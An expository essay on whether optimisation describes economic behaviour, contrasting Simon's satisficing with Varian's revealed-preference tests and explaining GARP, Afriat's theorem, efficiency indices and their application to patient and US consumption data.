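# Testing whether optimisation describes behaviour: Varian's revealed-preference approach and the heuristic alternative

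## Whether people optimise, and why it is disputed

In economics, the optimisation hypothesis is the claim that people and firms make the best choices available to them by some fixed standard. The standard is usually profit or cost for a firm, and for a consumer it is utility, a number that represents how highly the person ranks an option. Much of economic theory rests on this claim, and economists have disagreed for most of a century about whether it is true and whether its truth matters.

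In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that nobody has the knowledge or computing ability that optimising requires. He thought people get by with simpler methods. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (1990), the economist Hal Varian treated optimisation as a hypothesis to check against people's choices, and proposed measuring in money how far those choices fall short of the optimum. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Simon was mostly writing about how people decide and Varian about what they choose.

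### A shopper who optimises

A shopper has $24 to spend on bread at $2 a loaf and coffee at $4 a bag. Economists call any combination of goods a bundle, and all the bundles she can afford her budget set. Her budget set contains every bundle that costs $24 or less, including twelve loaves with no coffee and six bags of coffee with no bread.

An economist also needs a description of her tastes to predict what she buys. A utility function gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles she prefers. Suppose the number is the loaves multiplied by the bags. Ten loaves and one bag score 10, four loaves and four bags score 16, and six loaves and three bags score 18. That is the highest score in her budget set, so the model predicts that she buys six loaves and three bags. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring them all would not change the prediction.

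If the price of coffee rises to $6 a bag, the budget set shrinks, and the best bundle left in it is six loaves and two bags. The economist has predicted a change in behaviour from a change in prices, without asking the shopper anything. Even Simon (1978), the model's chief critic, called the theory "strikingly simple and beautiful" in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, and remarked that it lets economists predict behaviour, correctly or not, from their armchairs.

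Economists do not observe a shopper's utility function, only prices and purchases, so they have to infer her preferences from those. Suppose she buys six loaves and three bags when she could have afforded four of each. If she optimises, she ranks the bundle she bought at least as high as the one she didn't. Economists call this inference revealed preference, and Varian's approach builds on it.

### Simon's objection

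Simon traced his doubts to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. The two agencies' heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. According to the economics Simon had studied, they should have moved money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. They could not do this because neither could measure how much good a dollar did. They also saw the playgrounds differently, one as green spaces in a crowded city and the other as places where children could play together under adult guidance.

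Simon made this a general complaint in his 1955 article. To choose as the classical model describes, he argued, a person must attach a value to every possible outcome, which requires knowing in advance exactly what the outcomes are. She must also be able to rank any two outcomes consistently, however different, and know which outcome each option will bring, or at least the probability of each possible outcome. He wrote that there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people do, or can do, these computations when a choice has any complexity.

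Simon's example was chess. He estimated that looking ahead sixteen moves, eight for each player, gives about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences, far more than anyone could examine. A player who instead looks for a line leading to a clearly won position, and stops on finding one, can examine very few. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and needed fewer than a hundred sequences in each.

He called this kind of stopping satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. His other example was a house sale. The seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable, offers arrive one at a time, and she takes the first that meets her price. She may have to answer one offer before she hears the next, so she may never be able to choose between $16,000 and $25,000. This is a reply to the objection that a rational seller would hold out for the higher offer, which is better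 even though both are satisfactory.

A sufficiently well-informed seller could still optimise by working backwards from the last day on which she is willing to sell and calculating the best price to insist on each day before it. Simon did the mathematics in an appendix, but pointed out that the calculation requires practically complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. A seller without that information starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price. Simon expected people in general to behave this way, raising their standard (their "aspiration level") when good options come easily and lowering it when they do not.

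The term bounded rationality came slightly later, in 1957 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The term refers to Simon's view that people decide with limited information, time and computing ability, and that models of choice should describe how they decide within those limits. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the information or does not compare all the options. Satisficing is one example, and always buying the brand one bought last time is another.

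Many economists accepted the limits but still treated people as optimisers. In their models, searching takes time and effort, and the house seller maximises what she gets after subtracting those costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a common way for economists to model bounded rationality, with people as utility maximisers once the modeller has spelled out all the constraints they face. Simon thought this missed the point, because weighing the cost of another day's search against its likely return requires estimates that are themselves hard to get, in a situation already too complicated for the seller. He conceded that, in the long run, someone whose aspiration level keeps adapting might choose just as an optimiser would, once search costs are counted.

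Simon's 1955 article offers little evidence. He reported no experiments, described his method as "casual empiricism", and admitted that the unconscious mind might be a better decision-maker than the conscious one. By 1978 he could cite field studies of companies. In one, executives read the same business case and were asked to identify the company's main problem. Those from sales and accounting found a sales problem, while those from manufacturing found a problem of internal organisation. This is good evidence that people simplify a complicated situation according to their experience, but it does not show how much worse their decisions were than the best ones they could have made.

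### Friedman's as-if defence

Two years before Simon's article, the economist Milton Friedman published a defence of optimising models that, if accepted, would make most of these observations irrelevant. Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose in hand, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. His best-known illustration is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he calculates each one from the mathematics of the angles. He makes no such calculations, but he would not be an expert unless his shots came out much the same.

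Friedman likewise thought that firms behave as if they calculated the most profitable course of action, because those that stray too far from it tend to lose money and close. Habit or luck may have produced the right behaviour, but that does not matter for Friedman's purposes. A model meant to describe choices but not the thinking behind them is called an as-if model.

*The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later collection of papers on Friedman's essay, describes the essay as the most cited, influential and controversial piece of writing on method in twentieth-century economics. Simon replied to Friedman that economists need not settle for distant predictions, since they can watch people decide. But in saying that shoppers behave as if they maximised utility, Friedman had already conceded that they do not literally do so. Evidence that shoppers never calculate anything therefore does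 not refute him. His argument from survival is stronger for firms than for shoppers, though, because a household that buys too little coffee does not go bankrupt.

### Varian's question

Varian was dissatisfied with how economists tested their own models. They usually picked a formula for the utility function, estimated its parameters from data, and checked whether the estimates obeyed the restrictions that optimisation implies. He objected that the formula was often unnecessary, since one can test for optimisation by checking a list of inequalities between observed prices and purchases. He also objected that the statistical test does not show whether a consumer's mistakes are small or serious. If optimisation implies that two parameters add up to exactly one, and the data put their sum at 0.99, the test will reject optimisation with enough observations but not with only a few.

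Varian did not consider exact optimisation a very interesting hypothesis. He thought it very unlikely that firms exactly maximise profits, and even more unlikely that consumers exactly maximise utility. He wrote that economists usually care about "whether optimization is a reasonable way to describe some behavior". In most cases he was content with "nearly optimizing" choices, which fall short of the best one by only a little money.

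Because Varian assumed from the start that shoppers make mistakes, evidence of mistakes alone doesn't count against his approach. A psychologist would have to show that the mistakes are expensive, or that his test is so lenient that almost any behaviour would pass it.

Suppose that with coffee back at $4 the shopper buys eight loaves and two bags, which score 16 when she could have had 18. A bundle she likes equally well (about 5.7 loaves and 2.8 bags, if the shop sold fractions) would have cost about $22.63, so she has in effect wasted $1.37 of her $24, or a little under 6 per cent. Varian thought that how much waste counts as small depends on the problem, and tentatively suggested a limit of 5 per cent, a figure he borrowed from the significance tests he was criticising. The shopper's waste is just over that limit.

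A shopper can waste little money and still buy very different amounts from those the model predicts. The shopper here lost 6 per cent of her money, but she bought a third less coffee than predicted. Varian knew this could happen and counted it in favour of his measure, since money is what the mistake costs her. Someone forecasting coffee sales would care more about the error in quantity. Whether optimisation is a "reasonable" description therefore depends on what the description is for, and Varian's standard is better suited to judging how well people are doing for themselves than to predicting how much of something they will buy.

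### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Varian's 1990 paper does not discuss Simon, and little in it contradicts him. Much of the argument between defenders of optimisation and defenders of simple rules comes from treating the following questions as a single question.

A list of prices and purchases is enough to determine whether someone's choices fit some utility function. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that they do exactly when the choices never rank bundles in a certain kind of cycle, a condition economists call the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the theorem and its many extensions.

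When a person's choices do not fit optimisation, economists use efficiency indices to measure the misfit as a fraction of their spending.

*Is the person calculating?* Here the subject is what goes on before the purchase, and a list of purchases may be silent on it.

Whether a person's choices fit a utility function and whether she calculates are separate questions. A second shopper, who has never compared two bundles, might spend half her money on bread and half on coffee, whatever they cost. With coffee at $4 she buys six loaves and three bags, and with coffee at $6 she buys six loaves and two bags. The first shopper, who maximises loaves multiplied by bags, would buy the same bundles at any prices and any budget when she makes no mistakes. The second shopper's choices therefore fit a utility function with zero misfit, although she is following a heuristic. A third shopper might compare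 every bundle on a spreadsheet but mistype a price and buy the wrong one, so her choices need not fit a utility function even though she calculates.

Simon could cite the second shopper as someone who does not optimise in any sense he recognised, while Friedman could cite her as a success for the as-if model. Both would be right about her, so no number of her receipts could settle their disagreement.

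People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, and economics students often learn this as a consequence of utility maximisation. But the economist Gary Becker, whom Simon quoted and who did not oppose the classical theory, showed in 1962 that many other decision rules have the same consequence, including quite irrational ones. A higher price removes some bundles from the budget set, so purchases tend to shift whatever rule the buyer follows. To find out whether optimisation describes behaviour, economists therefore need a sharper test than falling demand, one that at least some ways of choosing would fail.

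## What optimisation implies for a list of observed choices

Two purchases can be enough to contradict optimisation. Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans. In January rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. In February rice costs $1 and beans cost $2, and she buys 1 kilo of rice and 4.5 of beans. She spends $10 each time.

At January's prices the February bundle would have cost $6.50, so she could have bought it and spent the other $3.50 on extra food. If she prefers more food to less, she would rank the February bundle with extras above the February bundle alone. She chose the January bundle instead, so she must rank it strictly above the February one. But in February the January bundle would have cost only $8, leaving $2 for extras, so by the same reasoning she must rank the February bundle strictly above the January one. No utility function,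 whatever its formula, can give each bundle a higher number than the other.

### From pairs of purchases to chains

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced this kind of reasoning in 1938 because he wanted a theory of demand that did without utility. Economists had largely stopped treating utility as a measurable psychological quantity, but they still built their theory on the rates at which a shopper would swap one good for another. Samuelson objected that we cannot know those rates by introspection any better than we can know utility, and found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in even the most modern work. He proposed to start from choices instead. The rice-and-beans shopper violates his condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who buys bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B should not buy B on another occasion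 when she could have afforded A.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a contradiction. Suppose another shopper also buys lentils and spends $5 in each of three months. The table gives the cost of each of her bundles at each month's prices.

| Prices | March bundle (2 rice, 1 beans) | April bundle (2 beans, 1 lentils) | May bundle (1 rice, 2 lentils) |
|---|---|---|---|
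| March: rice $2, beans $1, lentils $2 | $5 | $4 | $6 |
| April: rice $2, beans $2, lentils $1 | $6 | $5 | $4 |
| May: rice $1, beans $2, lentils $2 | $4 | $6 | $5 |

In March she could have afforded the April bundle but not the May one. In April she could have afforded the May bundle but not the March one, and in May she could have afforded the March bundle but not the April one. Any two of these purchases are consistent, but all three together are contradictory because she ranks the March bundle above April's, April's above May's and May's above March's.

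Economists did not know at first whether Samuelson's weak axiom was enough to guarantee a consistent ranking. As Peters and Wakker (1996) recount, Ville in 1946 and Houthakker in 1950 showed that one has to exclude loops of every length, and Rose proved in 1958 that the weak axiom does this when there are only two goods. With three or more goods, whether it does depends on the prices and budgets. *Transitivity of preferences* gives a condition, which an economist can check on every set of three price lists, for whether choices that pass the pairwise test could still contain a longer loop.

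A shopper directly reveals a preference for bundle A over bundle B if she bought A when B cost no more. The preference is strict if B cost less. She indirectly reveals a preference for A over B if a chain of direct preferences leads from A to B, as from March through April to May. GARP requires that whenever she directly or indirectly reveals a preference for A over B, A cost at least as much as B when she bought B.

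Houthakker's version, the strong axiom, is slightly stricter than GARP. Suppose a shopper faces the same prices twice, spends the same amount, and buys different bundles. This violates the strong axiom, which describes someone with a single best bundle in each budget set. GARP allows it, because she may like the two bundles equally well.

### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the economist knows what a shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income, but nobody has such a record. Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a 1964 discussion paper published as an article in 1967, started from a finite list of purchases instead.

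Number the purchases, and write x<sub>t</sub> for the bundle bought on occasion t and p<sub>t</sub> for the prices at the time. Then p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>s</sub> is what bundle s would have cost on occasion t. Economists call a list of purchases rationalisable if some utility function fits it, meaning that each bundle bought has the highest number, or ties for it, in its budget set. According to Afriat's theorem, the following statements are either all true of a list or all false:

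1. Some utility function fits the list, and under it there is always a slightly different bundle that the shopper would like better.
2. The list satisfies GARP.
3. One can find a number U<sub>t</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub> (lambda) for each purchase so that, for every pair of purchases s and t, U<sub>s</sub> ≤ U<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub>(p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>s</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>t</sub>).
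4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the list. (Increasing means that more is better, and concave means roughly that extra amounts add less and less.)

The inequalities in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, interpret U<sub>t</sub> as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ<sub>t</sub> as the extra utility that one more dollar would have brought at the time. The bracket is the extra money that bundle s would have cost. So bundle s can be better than bundle t by at most λ<sub>t</sub> times its extra cost. If bundle s would have been cheaper, the bracket is negative, and bundle s has to be worse by at least λ<sub>t</sub> times the saving.

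At January prices, the rice-and-beans shopper's February bundle would have cost $3.50 less than the January bundle, so U<sub>Feb</sub> ≤ U<sub>Jan</sub> − 3.5λ<sub>Jan</sub>. At February prices, the January bundle would have cost $2 less than the February bundle, so U<sub>Jan</sub> ≤ U<sub>Feb</sub> − 2λ<sub>Feb</sub>. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3.5λ<sub>Jan</sub> − 2λ<sub>Feb</sub>, which is impossible when both λ values are positive.

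Samuelson had wanted to dispense with utility, but Afriat's theorem shows that if a shopper's choices satisfy GARP, they can be described as maximising a utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues call GARP the "only" consequence of utility maximisation for such data, so if a shopper's choices satisfy it, no other test on the same prices and purchases could show that they are inconsistent with utility maximisation.

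The equivalence of the first and last statements also limits what anyone can learn from such a list. Economists usually assume that utility functions are continuous, increasing and concave. If any utility function of the first kind fits a finite list of purchases at fixed prices per unit, one with all three properties fits it too, so such a list can never refute those properties separately.

### Why the theorem holds

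An optimiser satisfies GARP, and *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. In a loop of revealed preferences, each bundle has at least as much utility as the next, and the last has at least as much as the first, so all of them have equal utility. If one step were strict, the shopper could have afforded the next bundle plus some extras, so the next bundle would have lower utility than the one chosen. That contradicts the equality, so no step can be strict.

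Surprisingly, a list without such loops always has a utility function. For example, the bread-and-coffee shopper from the previous section had $24 and paid $2 a loaf. When coffee cost $4 a bag, she bought six loaves and three bags (the cheap-week bundle). When it cost $6, she bought six loaves and two bags (the dear-week bundle). Suppose we know nothing about her tastes.

We can give the cheap-week bundle a utility of 10 and set its λ at 1. In the cheap week the dear-week bundle would have cost $20, which is $4 less than she spent, so its utility can be at most 6, and we choose 6. In the dear week the cheap-week bundle would have cost $30, which is $6 more than she spent, so the inequality requires 10 ≤ 6 + 6λ. Any dear-week λ of at least two-thirds satisfies this, so we can again choose 1.

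Each purchase sets a ceiling on the utility of every possible bundle. The ceiling from the cheap week is 10 plus the bundle's cost at that week's prices minus $24, and the ceiling from the expensive week is 6 plus its cost at the expensive week's prices minus $24. A bundle's utility is defined as the lower of its two ceilings. Anything she could have afforded in the cheap week costs at most $24 at that week's prices, so its utility is at most 10, which is the utility of what she bought. Likewise, anything she could have afforded in the expensive week has a utility of at most 6, the utility of what she bought then, so the function fits both purchases.

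Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, show how to find the utilities and λs for a list of any length that satisfies GARP. They first assume that there are no exact ties in cost. The list must then contain at least one purchase made when every other bundle on it cost more. Otherwise one could step from each purchase to a bundle that was cheaper at the time, and since the list is finite, the steps would eventually return to an earlier bundle, which GARP forbids. They set that purchase aside, find another like it among those left, and continue until one remains. Then they put the purchases back in reverse order. Each returning bundle gets a utility low enough to fit under the ceilings set by those already there. Because all of those bundles cost more at its prices, its λ can always be made large enough to put its own ceiling above their utilities.

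This last step fails when there are ties, because multiplying a cost difference of zero by a larger λ changes nothing. Fostel and colleagues note that Afriat's own proof is correct only when there are no ties. Diewert in 1973 and Varian in 1982 gave complete proofs.

More than one function can fit the same purchases, so the constructed function can't be assumed to describe the shopper's real tastes. The one above gives 2 points for each loaf, 6 for each of the first two bags of coffee and 4 for each further bag, less a constant. The function from the previous section, loaves multiplied by bags, fits the same two purchases. If coffee cost $5, the constructed function would have her buy seven loaves and two bags, and the other would have her buy six loaves and 2.4 bags. Fostel and colleagues give an extreme case. If she could not afford any other bundle on the list each time she bought something,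 the numbers can rank her bundles in any order. She passes the test because none of her choices can be compared with each other, and cases like this can make the test too easy.

### Varian's algorithm

A loop can involve any number of purchases in any order, so checking every loop soon becomes impractical. Ten purchases allow 1,112,073 of them. In 1982, Varian described a way to check them all at once. He also gave GARP its name; Afriat had called the condition cyclical consistency.

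The computer first makes a table like the one for March, April and May, with the cost of every bundle at every set of prices. It then marks each case in which another bundle would have cost no more than the one bought at those prices, which gives all the direct preferences. For the shopper who bought lentils, it marks March over April, April over May, and May over March.

A method that Warshall published in 1962 finds the indirect preferences. The computer uses each purchase in turn as an intermediate. If there is a mark for A over the intermediate and one for the intermediate over B, the computer adds a mark for A over B. With March as the intermediate, the marks for May over March and March over April produce one for May over April. With April as the intermediate, the computer adds March over May. Once it has gone through every purchase, every chain of any length has a mark. Mathematicians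 call the completed table the transitive closure.

Finally, the computer checks each mark for A over B to see whether A was strictly cheaper than B when the shopper bought B. The mark for March over May is such a case, since in May she spent $5 when the March bundle would have cost $4. The list fails GARP if there is even one such case and satisfies it otherwise. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so ten purchases need about a thousand steps and a hundred need about a million.

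One can also test a list by solving the Afriat inequalities directly with linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand prefer a simpler set, which they call the Varian inequalities and which need only one score per purchase. Purchase A must score at least as high as purchase B if B cost no more than A when the shopper bought A, and higher if B cost less. With a further reformulation, the inequalities stay manageable even when some prices or quantities are missing and have to be treated as unknowns, although solving them can then take far more computing.

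### Tests for firms

Firms are easier to test, because economists can calculate profit from prices and quantities and do not have to infer it. A plan is a list of what a firm produces and what it uses up. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to check firms' records without assuming a formula for their technology. The profit a firm earned must be at least as high as any other plan on record would have earned at the same prices:

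p<sub>t</sub>·y<sub>t</sub> ≥ p<sub>t</sub>·y<sub>s</sub> for all s and t,

where y<sub>t</sub> is the plan for period t, with outputs counted as positive and inputs as negative. Varian called this the Weak Axiom of Profit Maximization. It is sufficient as well as necessary, as GARP is for consumers. If a record passes, one can construct a technology under which every plan was the most profitable available. There is no need to look for chains, since every comparison is in dollars at a single set of prices.

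Suppose a bakery sells bread at $3 a loaf and labour is its only input. In the first year it pays $20 an hour and makes 100 loaves in 10 hours, for a profit of $100. In the second year it pays $25 an hour and makes 120 loaves in 11 hours, for a profit of $85. At the first year's wage, the second year's plan would have earned $140 instead of $100, so the bakery fails the test of profit maximisation.

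A firm may also minimise costs without choosing the most profitable amount to produce. For this weaker claim Varian compared each plan only with those that produced at least as much. What the firm paid for its inputs must be no more than the inputs of any such plan would have cost at the same input prices:

w<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>t</sub> ≤ w<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>s</sub> whenever plan s produced at least as much as plan t,

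where w<sub>t</sub> stands for the input prices and x<sub>t</sub> now for the inputs. The bakery passes. Its 100 loaves cost $200 in wages, and the later plan, the only one that produced more, would have cost $220 at the same wage. As far as these records show, the bakery produced its bread cheaply but made too little of it in the earlier year.

Both tests assume that every recorded plan was possible in every period. Perhaps the bakers learned during the earlier year how to make 120 loaves in 11 hours, and could not have done it before. Varian suggested looking at the pattern of failures. If most of them show that a firm would have done better with a plan it adopted later, technical progress or learning may explain them. If one firm accounts for most of them, it may not have access to the same technology as the others.

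### What the consumer test takes for granted

The test for consumers depends on stable tastes in the same way. The rice-and-beans shopper may have had guests in January who liked rice, and bought the right food for them. If tastes can change freely between purchases, each bundle can be the best one by the tastes of the day, and no list of purchases can fail the test.

The test also assumes that the shopper spends her whole budget and always wants something more. The economist usually does not know her income and uses her spending instead, which is reasonable if she always has a use for another dollar, as Fostel and colleagues point out. Without some such assumption, any choices would pass the test, since a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles is optimising whatever she buys.

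She also spends money on rent and bus fares, and may save some. An economist who tests only her food purchases assumes that food is weakly separable from everything else, meaning that the rate at which she would swap rice for beans does not depend on how much she has of other things. If eating rice in restaurants all through February made her want beans at home, this assumption is false, and she could fail the test on food while optimising over everything she buys. Demuynck and Hjertstrand write that every empirical study using consumption data relies on weak separability, explicitly or implicitly. Economists can test for it when they have data on the other goods, but a two-step procedure that Varian proposed in 1983 rejects it too often, and the exact test is hard to compute for large datasets. Recording more goods is not a simple solution, because Crawford and Tian (2026) show in *The Empirical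 Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that almost any behaviour satisfies GARP when the data cover enough goods.

If the records come from a household, the test treats the household as one person. Two people who each have consistent tastes may still buy inconsistently together if one has more say in some months than in others.

The goods should also come in any quantity. The argument that a cheaper bundle must be worse relies on the shopper spending what is left over, and a shopper with $1 left cannot buy half of a $2 loaf. Dziewulski and colleagues report a result by Polisson and Quah that an optimiser who can buy only whole units may violate GARP. This problem does not arise if she can spend the change on at least one good that comes in any quantity, even if the economist has no record of that good.

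Varian called tests of this kind "sharp", because a list either passes exactly or fails. The rice-and-beans shopper, who could have saved $3.50 in January and $2 in February, fails, and so would a shopper who could have saved only a cent each time.

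## Measuring how far choices fall short of optimal

Even a small mistake can violate GARP. Economists usually handle such mistakes by adding an error term to the model and testing whether random variation alone could explain the gap between model and data. Because the result depends on the number of observations, Varian proposed measuring how much a departure from optimal choice costs (its economic significance) instead of how sure we can be that it exists (its statistical significance).

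For a firm the cost is easy to work out. If the plan from period s would have earned more at period t's prices than the plan the firm chose, the loss is

r = (p<sub>t</sub>·y<sub>s</sub>) / (p<sub>t</sub>·y<sub>t</sub>) − 1,

which is the extra profit as a fraction of the actual profit. The bakery from the previous section earned $100 in its first year and could have earned $140, so r is 40 per cent. Its loss from overpaying for inputs is zero, since it passed the cost test. Varian suggested listing these losses beside the observations, or reporting the average or the largest.

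Varian's 5 per cent limit has a weak basis. He wrote in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990) that he chose it "perhaps for sentimental reasons". It is a share of someone's money, which is unrelated to the 5 per cent used in significance tests, the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. Five per cent of a grocery bill may be trivial, but a bakery whose costs run 5 per cent above its rivals' could go out of business.

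### Shrinking the budgets

Consumers are harder to measure because nobody observes their utility. Afriat's solution was to disregard revealed preferences that rest on small differences in cost. His method sets a fraction e between 0 and 1 and counts a purchase as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Setting e to 1 gives the ordinary test, while at 0.9 a $10 purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that would have cost $9 or less. Lowering e removes preferences until no contradiction remains, and the Afriat efficiency index is the largest e at which the purchases pass. Many papers call it the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI.

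The rice-and-beans shopper spent $10 in each month. The February bundle would have cost $6.50 in January, and the January bundle would have cost $8 in February. When e is 0.9, both purchases still reveal a preference, so the contradiction remains. Once e drops below 0.8, the February purchase no longer reveals that she prefers the February bundle to the January one. The contradiction then disappears, so her Afriat index is 0.8.

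A computer finds the index by repeated halving. If 1 fails and 0.5 passes, for example, it tries 0.75 next, and it keeps halving the remaining range after each result. About ten rounds of Varian's GARP algorithm bring it within a thousandth of the answer. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, say economists use the index far more than any other mainly because it is easy to calculate.

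Strictly, the index is a limit and not the "largest e", because the rice-and-beans shopper still fails at exactly 0.8 and passes at every smaller fraction. This matters when two bundles cost exactly the same. Suppose the January bundle would have cost $10 in February instead of $8. She would still fail GARP, because in January she could have bought the February bundle and kept $3.50. But shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the contradiction, so her index is 1. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, an index of 1 does not guarantee that someone's choices satisfy GARP.

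### A separate index for each purchase

The Afriat index gives one number for a whole list of purchases, so it does not show which of them caused the contradictions. Varian wanted one number per observation, more like the residuals of a statistical model. He gave each purchase its own fraction e<sub>t</sub> and looked for the fractions closest to 1 that remove all contradictions, for example by minimising the sum of (1 − e<sub>t</sub>)².

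We can remove the rice-and-beans shopper's contradiction by lowering either January's fraction to 0.65 or February's to 0.8. Lowering February's is the smaller change, so January keeps a score of 1 and February gets 0.8.

With many purchases and overlapping loops, the search becomes difficult, so Varian offered a shortcut in his paper on revealed preference tests. For each purchase, he took all the bundles that the shopper's choices revealed to be at least as good as the one she bought, found the cheapest at that day's prices, and divided its cost by what she spent. This gives 0.65 for January and 0.8 for February. These scores are too harsh, because correcting one purchase is usually enough to break a loop. He therefore corrected only the purchase with the score closest to 1 in each loop, and repeated the process until no loops remained. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a more recent method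 that finds the best set of fractions directly, by adding them as unknowns to the Varian inequalities.

### Three other measures

Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to count how many purchases one can keep without a contradiction. Either of the rice-and-beans purchases is consistent by itself, so the score is one out of two. Varian objected that this method throws out a purchase even if it violates GARP only slightly. A shopper who could have saved just a cent each month would also score one out of two.

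The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011, is based on the idea that a trader could exploit an inconsistent shopper. Suppose the trader can buy at either month's prices. He buys the February bundle at January's prices for $6.50 and the January bundle at February's prices for $8. He then sells her each bundle in the month when she wanted it, for the $10 she was willing to pay. He spends $14.50 and receives $20, so his profit is $5.50, or 27.5 per cent of her spending.

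When a record contains several loops, the index is the average over all of them. The number of loops grows so fast that this average is very hard to compute, although Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that the largest and smallest values are not. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, average only over loops of two purchases. The shopper who bought rice, beans and lentils would look perfectly consistent by that measure, since her only loop has three purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) defines the trader's profit for loops of any length.

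Mark Dean and Daniel Martin's minimum cost index (2016) is the lowest cost of disregarding enough revealed preferences to leave no loops. Disregarding the January preference costs $3.50, the amount she could have saved that month, and disregarding the February preference costs $2. The index takes the smaller amount, which is $2 out of $20, or 10 per cent.

The indices can rank the same two people differently:

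| Measure | Rice and beans (two purchases) | Rice, beans and lentils (three purchases) |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat index | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian's separate indices | 1 and 0.8 | 1, 1 and 0.8 |
| Houtman-Maks | 1 of 2 consistent | 2 of 3 consistent |
| Money pump (all loops) | 27.5% | 20% |
| Minimum cost | 10% | 6.7% |

The two shoppers have the same Afriat index. The one who bought lentils scores better on every other measure, partly because she made three purchases and has to give up only one preference to be consistent.

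No measure has every desirable property. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, a 2024 paper, classes the Afriat and Varian indices as continuous but not accurate. A tiny price change barely moves the Afriat index, for example, but the index can be perfect even when GARP fails. The paper classes the Houtman-Maks index as accurate but not continuous. That index is never perfect when GARP fails, but a one-cent price change can turn a consistent purchase into one that must be dropped from the data.

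### Thirty-eight hospital patients

Varian tested his separate indices on data that Raymond Battalio and colleagues published in 1973. The consumers were 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital who, as part of their treatment, worked for tokens and spent them on cigarettes, sweets, milk, clothes, locker rental and admission to dances. Over seven weeks the experimenters halved and doubled the prices of groups of goods, so some prices varied by a factor of four.

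Twenty-nine patients satisfied GARP exactly. The other nine made 14 inefficient choices between them. Eight of these were 97 to 99 per cent efficient, four were 93 to 96 per cent, one was 91 per cent and one was 81 per cent. Varian counted 256 choices, but 38 patients over seven weeks make 266. Correcting the total hardly changes the percentage of choices that were at least 95 per cent efficient, which is about 98 per cent (261 of 266).

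The result looks better when we count choices rather than patients. Four of the 38 patients made at least one choice below 95 per cent efficiency, so 89 per cent of patients met the standard throughout. Varian's method also attributes inefficiency to as few purchases as possible. By his stricter first index, 22 choices were inefficient, 16 of them below 95 per cent, and the worst was 59 per cent efficient. By that index, 94 per cent of choices would still meet the standard.

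Some of the failures may be recording errors. Battalio and colleagues reported that a one-token error could explain the violations of at least five patients. Varian concluded that the patients' behaviour was very close to optimising and took this as support for the standard model of the consumer. Most of the inconsistencies wasted little of the patients' budgets, but the results don't show how many inconsistencies careless shoppers would have produced at the same prices.

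### Money-metric utility and American consumption

The measures so far use only prices and purchases. An economist who has also estimated a utility function can measure waste more directly. The money-metric utility of a bundle is the least a shopper could spend, at given prices, to be as well off as with that bundle. The bread-and-coffee shopper who spent $24 on eight loaves and two bags could have been as well off for about $22.63. Dividing $22.63 by $24 gives an efficiency of about 94 per cent.

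In his paper on optimising models, Varian applied this measure to total American spending on durable goods, nondurable goods and services from 1947 to 1987. He treated the country as one consumer with a Cobb-Douglas utility function, under which the best choice keeps each category's share of spending constant. Using the average shares in the data (15 per cent for durables, 46 for nondurables and 39 for services), he found that waste averaged 2.0 per cent a year and was highest, at 7.4 per cent, in 1947 and 1948. He concluded that aggregate behaviour was not very different from optimising behaviour.

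Measured waste depends on how one estimates the shares. A regression fitted to the quantities people bought gave average waste of about 5 per cent, and 19 per cent in the worst years.

These figures also probably do not measure waste by consumers at all. The American data satisfy GARP exactly, as data from steadily growing economies nearly always do, so by Afriat's theorem some utility function fits them with no waste. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2014) show in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* how to split money-metric misfit into a part due to inconsistent choices and a part due to the wrong formula for utility. Here the first part is zero, so the whole 2 per cent comes from the formula.

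The formula fits badly. Varian's price and quantity figures show that services rose from 22 per cent of spending in 1947 to 57 per cent in 1987, while the formula holds them at 39 per cent. It predicts 75 per cent more services than Americans bought in 1947. In 1987 they bought 46 per cent more than it predicts, yet the measured waste that year is only 6.4 per cent. Varian acknowledged that spending on services had shifted and that a more flexible function would fit better, so he concluded that 2 per cent was an upper limit on the waste.

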